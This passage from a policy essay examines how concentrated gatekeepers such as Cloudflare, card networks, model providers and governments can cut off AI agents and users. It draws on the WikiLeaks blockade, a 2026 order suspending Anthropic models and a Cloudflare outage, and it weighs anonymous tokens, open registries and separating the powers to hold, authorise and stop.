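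The closest thing to a test case is another dispute with Perplexity. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the company of using disguised crawlers and removed it from its list of verified bots. Cloudflare had registered new domains, told all bots to stay out, and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about the pages. Perplexity replied that it visited pages in response to requests from real users, and that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, a hosted browser service, for Perplexity's. Anyone could repeat the experiment with new domains, but Cloudflare held most of the evidence, including a traffic count that no one else could check.

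The same problem affects the public debate about bots. According to a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Davi Ottenheimer complained that Cloudflare's chief executive used a figure for web pages alone when he put automated traffic at about 58%. Cloudflare's own dashboard showed that about two-thirds of all requests came from humans.

Cloudflare doesn't need detailed records about anyone to admit or refuse an agent. It needs the agent's domain, a contact address and a rough count of its requests, so it would keep this power even if it deleted all its logs.

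### WikiLeaks and the card networks

When a few large companies refuse to serve a small organisation, the effect can be nearly as strong as a legal ban. WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, began releasing American diplomatic cables on 28 November 2010. Amazon stopped hosting the WikiLeaks website on 1 December, after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff asked the company about it. PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had cut off donations by 7 December, and Bank of America followed.

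No court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law, and no official seems to have ordered the payment companies to block payments to it. PayPal pointed to a State Department letter telling WikiLeaks that its conduct was illegal. In January 2011 the Treasury said it didn't have enough evidence to put WikiLeaks on a sanctions list, but the companies kept their blockade in place. In October 2011 WikiLeaks said it had lost 95% of its income, and it suspended publishing to raise money.

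WikiLeaks replaced Amazon's servers within days, and supporters put up more than a thousand copies of the site. Replacing the card networks was much harder. The spam sellers in McCoy and colleagues' study usually found another bank when one dropped them, but switching banks doesn't help if Visa itself refuses the payment. A lawsuit eventually succeeded in Iceland, where the Supreme Court ordered a local card processor in April 2013 to reopen the account that collected WikiLeaks' donations, more than two years after the blockade began.

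The companies needed only the recipient's name, not the donors' identities or opinions, although their records would have shown who gave money and how much. An agent service could be cut off in the same way. If the three main model providers dropped Shopagent and the two main card networks refused its payments, it could switch to an open-weight model fairly quickly, but few of its customers would adopt an unfamiliar way of paying.

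### A government order

In June 2026 the US government got a much larger product withdrawn in an evening. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

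The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it argued that the technique exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Officials had reason to worry, since Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding flaws that hackers could exploit. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), the alarm began with a report from security researchers at Amazon, which is Anthropic's main cloud provider and also sells its own models. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith, but the case shows that one company can be an AI developer's supplier, its competitor and the source of a security report about its models.

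Anthropic then trained a new safety filter with the government's help. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 was widely available again by 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for American organisations that the government had approved.

There is no sign that anyone used customers' records to justify the order, because Amazon's researchers could test the model themselves. A lack of records may even have made the shutdown broader. Anthropic doesn't explain why Americans had to lose access too, but a provider that can't tell which customers are foreign nationals can obey only by cutting off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider controls based on their users' nationality.

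Such controls would spare most customers the next time a government orders a product withdrawn. They would also make such an order more likely, since taking a product away from hundreds of millions of people is politically difficult, and taking it away only from Nigerians or Brazilians is much easier. More detailed records let a government restrict access more precisely, which is an advantage only if it has chosen the right people to restrict.

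Outsiders have difficulty seeing how it chooses. Four days before the order, Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, warned that President Trump's new executive order on AI relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, pointed out that in October the administration still had not published its framework for vetting models. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in law, with published technical grounds.

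### When the bot detector broke

A shared system can also cut people off by accident. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare took a large part of the web, including ChatGPT and X, offline for about three hours.

According to Cloudflare, the fault was in the software it uses to distinguish bots from people. This software relies on a file listing signs of automation, and Cloudflare sends a fresh copy to its whole network every few minutes. A change to a database's permissions caused many entries to be listed twice, which pushed the file past a fixed limit of 200 entries and crashed the software on machines around the world. Engineers first suspected an attack. Some customers couldn't switch Cloudflare off because the login page for its control panel depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed.

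Websites on an older version of the system stayed up, but that version scored every visitor as a bot, so sites that blocked bots turned away many ordinary people.

This mattered because so many websites depended on the same live check, and stored records played no part in it. As more websites rely on one company to recognise agents, it matters more what each website does when that company's check is unavailable. If Bootshop lets everyone in, an attacker has a few hours without checks, but if it lets nobody in, it loses a morning's sales. A boot shop should probably accept the risk and stay open, while a bank should probably close its transfer page until the check is working again.

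### Would anonymous tokens have gatekeepers too?

PACT would hide visitors' identities from websites, but someone would still have to decide which issuers' tokens to accept. ai.rud.is calls this the most consequential decision in the design. It compares PACT to Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that would have let websites check whether a visitor's software was trustworthy. Google dropped that proposal in 2023 after critics said it would give a few companies a veto over which browsers could use the web.

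The argument doesn't need anyone to act badly. A token starts as a convenience that lets people skip a puzzle. As more people carry one, websites learn something from its absence. Suppose 900 people and 100 bots visit a site, and no bot has a token:

| People with tokens | Visitors without tokens | Share of them that are bots |
|---|---|---|
| 90 (10%) | 810 people, 100 bots | 11% |
| 450 (50%) | 450 people, 100 bots | 18% |
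| 810 (90%) | 90 people, 100 bots | 53% |

A website now has good reason to treat the last 90 people as probable bots, even though they haven't changed their behaviour. According to the post, this group is likely to include users of old hardware, unusual browsers and Tor (a network that hides internet addresses), as well as archives and security researchers whose programs have no relationship with any issuer.

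It also predicts a market in tokens. To stop people from selling them, issuers would have to limit how many each person gets, and the simplest way to count people is to count devices. Device makers would then become gatekeepers too. It sets demanding conditions for an acceptable system: many independent issuers, an appeal for anyone they refuse, a firm guarantee that nobody can link tokens to their holders, no penalty for visitors without a token, and an exception for research, archiving and accessibility tools.

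The design that has since emerged meets the first condition in principle, because each website or moderation service can choose which issuers it trusts. But each has a reason to choose few and to leave out new ones. PACT protects Maria's privacy by hiding which issuer vouched for her, so everyone's starting allowance has to suit the weakest issuer on the list. Adding a small, unfamiliar issuer could therefore reduce access for every honest visitor who already has a token from a large one.

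### Can openness keep the gates open?

Cloudflare responded to some of its critics in October 2025 with a format for registries that anyone can publish, even as an email attachment. A website can use several registries at once, and Cloudflare expects owners to keep their choices when they switch CDNs.

This answers the claim that only Cloudflare can vouch for an agent, but it doesn't give other lists the same reach. Most website owners will never compare registries, and Hogg and Hwang stress how much power a company has when it sets the default. The best test of openness would be whether Cloudflare's control panel offered an outsider's registry as prominently as its own.

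Cloudflare can also reply that site owners decide which agents to admit. Bootshop owns its website and doesn't have to admit every agent. That is a strong reply to anyone who wants to make shops accept agents. It is weaker when millions of owners follow Cloudflare's recommendation, because an agent that Cloudflare misjudges then loses access to much of the web at once and can't regain it by persuading a single owner.

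Another option is a free certifier modelled on Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that began giving websites free encryption certificates in 2015, when most had to pay for them and install them by hand. It now serves hundreds of millions of sites, but it grew so large because it checks very little. Its software confirms only that the applicant controls the domain, not who they are or what they intend. An agent developer can already prove control of a domain by publishing a key there.

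A certifier would be more useful if it also confirmed a contact address and a responsible person. If each check took ten minutes of staff time at $30 an hour, checking a million agents would cost $5 million. Donors might pay that, which would spare small developers a fee. The checks would not show that an agent was safe. According to ai.rud.is, website certificates stopped being a sign of trust once everyone could get one. The same would probably happen to free agent certificates, which is fine if their purpose is to let a shop contact someone.

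Voluntary standards help mainly by making companies easier to replace. Agent Community calls for agents to support several types of signature and for all checkers to report failures in the same way, so that a website could switch checkers without losing much. Outsiders can read and dispute drafts at the IETF, but large companies, unlike hobbyists, can pay engineers to write them full time.

Limiting compulsory checks to high-risk services would help small agents most. If the law required signatures only for tasks such as moving money or managing hospital equipment, a developer who couldn't get one would be shut out of those markets but not the rest of the web. A law could also forbid penalties for unsigned visitors elsewhere, but a regulator would struggle to tell a penalty from an ordinary measure to prevent server overload.

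### Three holders or thirty?

One advantage of concentration is that few companies have to cooperate to stop an agent. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 million people use agents and their prompts are divided equally among the providers. Each provider has a 95% chance of acting within an hour when another warns it about an operator, and a 2% chance each year of having its records stolen.

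| | 3 providers | 30 providers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all of them act within the hour | 86% | 21% |
| People exposed by one theft | 100 million | 10 million |
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 6% | 45% |
| Average number of people exposed per year | 6 million | 6 million |

With thirty providers, a banned operator can nearly always find one that hasn't acted yet. Thefts of records are smaller but more frequent, and the average number of people exposed is the same. Small providers may also have worse security, which would raise that average. So spreading customers among more companies prevents the largest thefts without making the typical customer any safer from theft.

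Spreading the records across more companies gives more protection against deliberate abuse. A government that wants to search everyone's prompts has to persuade thirty legal departments instead of three, and one refusal may bring the matter to court. A company that unfairly bans a customer also does less harm if the customer can turn to 29 others.

Another way to spread records is to keep different kinds of records about one person at different companies. If one company has Elena's prompts, another her website visits and a third her payments, a thief who breaks into one gets only part of the picture, and the number of providers that must act to stop her agent stays the same. For ordinary users, this seems the better way to divide records. It would mean stopping a company like Google from combining its model, browser and payment records, which is at least easier than creating 27 new model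 providers.

### Holding, authorising and stopping

American phone companies once had a similar problem. When the law began to let customers keep their numbers when they switched carriers, every carrier needed the same database, and none wanted a competitor to run it. The regulator required a neutral administrator. Lockheed Martin, the aerospace company, was running the database when it set out to buy a satellite communications firm. The purchase would have made Lockheed a carrier too, so in 1999 it sold the unit that ran the database, which became Neustar.

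One could separate the powers to hold agents' logs, to authorise access to them, and to stop agents. The provider would hold the logs, and a court or another independent body would have to authorise anyone who wanted to open them. The provider, CDN or bank could stop an agent immediately on its own judgement, but only for a short time, say 72 hours. A longer ban would need the independent body's approval if the customer objected.

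A model provider has to read prompts to answer them and can always refuse to answer, so it can't give up either of those powers. But it can give up the final say over whether a ban or freeze stands. Under that arrangement, Anthropic could still have banned the espionage group immediately, and the evidence in its logs would easily have justified making the ban permanent. PayPal could still have frozen WikiLeaks' account on a Saturday, but by the following week it would have had to justify the freeze with stronger grounds than a letter addressed to someone else.

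The WikiLeaks case also shows why controlling access to records isn't enough. The payment companies cut off donations without having to open any records. A rule that required investigators to get a judge's approval to read Elena's prompts, but let a card network cut her off permanently, would protect her privacy but not her ability to buy food.

Independent review would cost money, though perhaps less than it sounds. If a provider suspended 3,000 accounts a day and one customer in ten objected, reviewers would face 300 cases a day. At half an hour each, that is full-time work for about 19 people. A large provider could afford this. A small one might have to share a reviewer with others, and that reviewer would need protection from the companies that pay for the reviews.

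Separation would have helped less with the June 2026 order, because the government both made the decision and had the power to enforce it. Separation helps only if the body that authorises a halt is independent of the officials who want it. A judge could have allowed a three-day suspension on the evening of 12 June and asked for the evidence by Monday. It is impossible to say whether the models would have come back sooner, but Anthropic would at least have known what it had to answer.

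Separation also does not prevent outages, and it could cause more of them. If every request had to pass through three independent services, each working 99.9% of the time, total downtime would rise from about 9 hours a year to about 26. Of the three, only the company that can stop an agent should therefore handle live traffic. The registry can supply its list in advance, and the authorising body can work from the logs afterwards.

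Providers would still have to warn each other about a banned operator. They could share a code computed from the operator's payment details without sharing any prompts. A ban would then be almost as hard to evade with thirty providers as with three. But this would also create a shared blacklist, and one company's mistake could shut an innocent customer out of all thirty. Each entry would therefore need an expiry date and the name of the company that made it.
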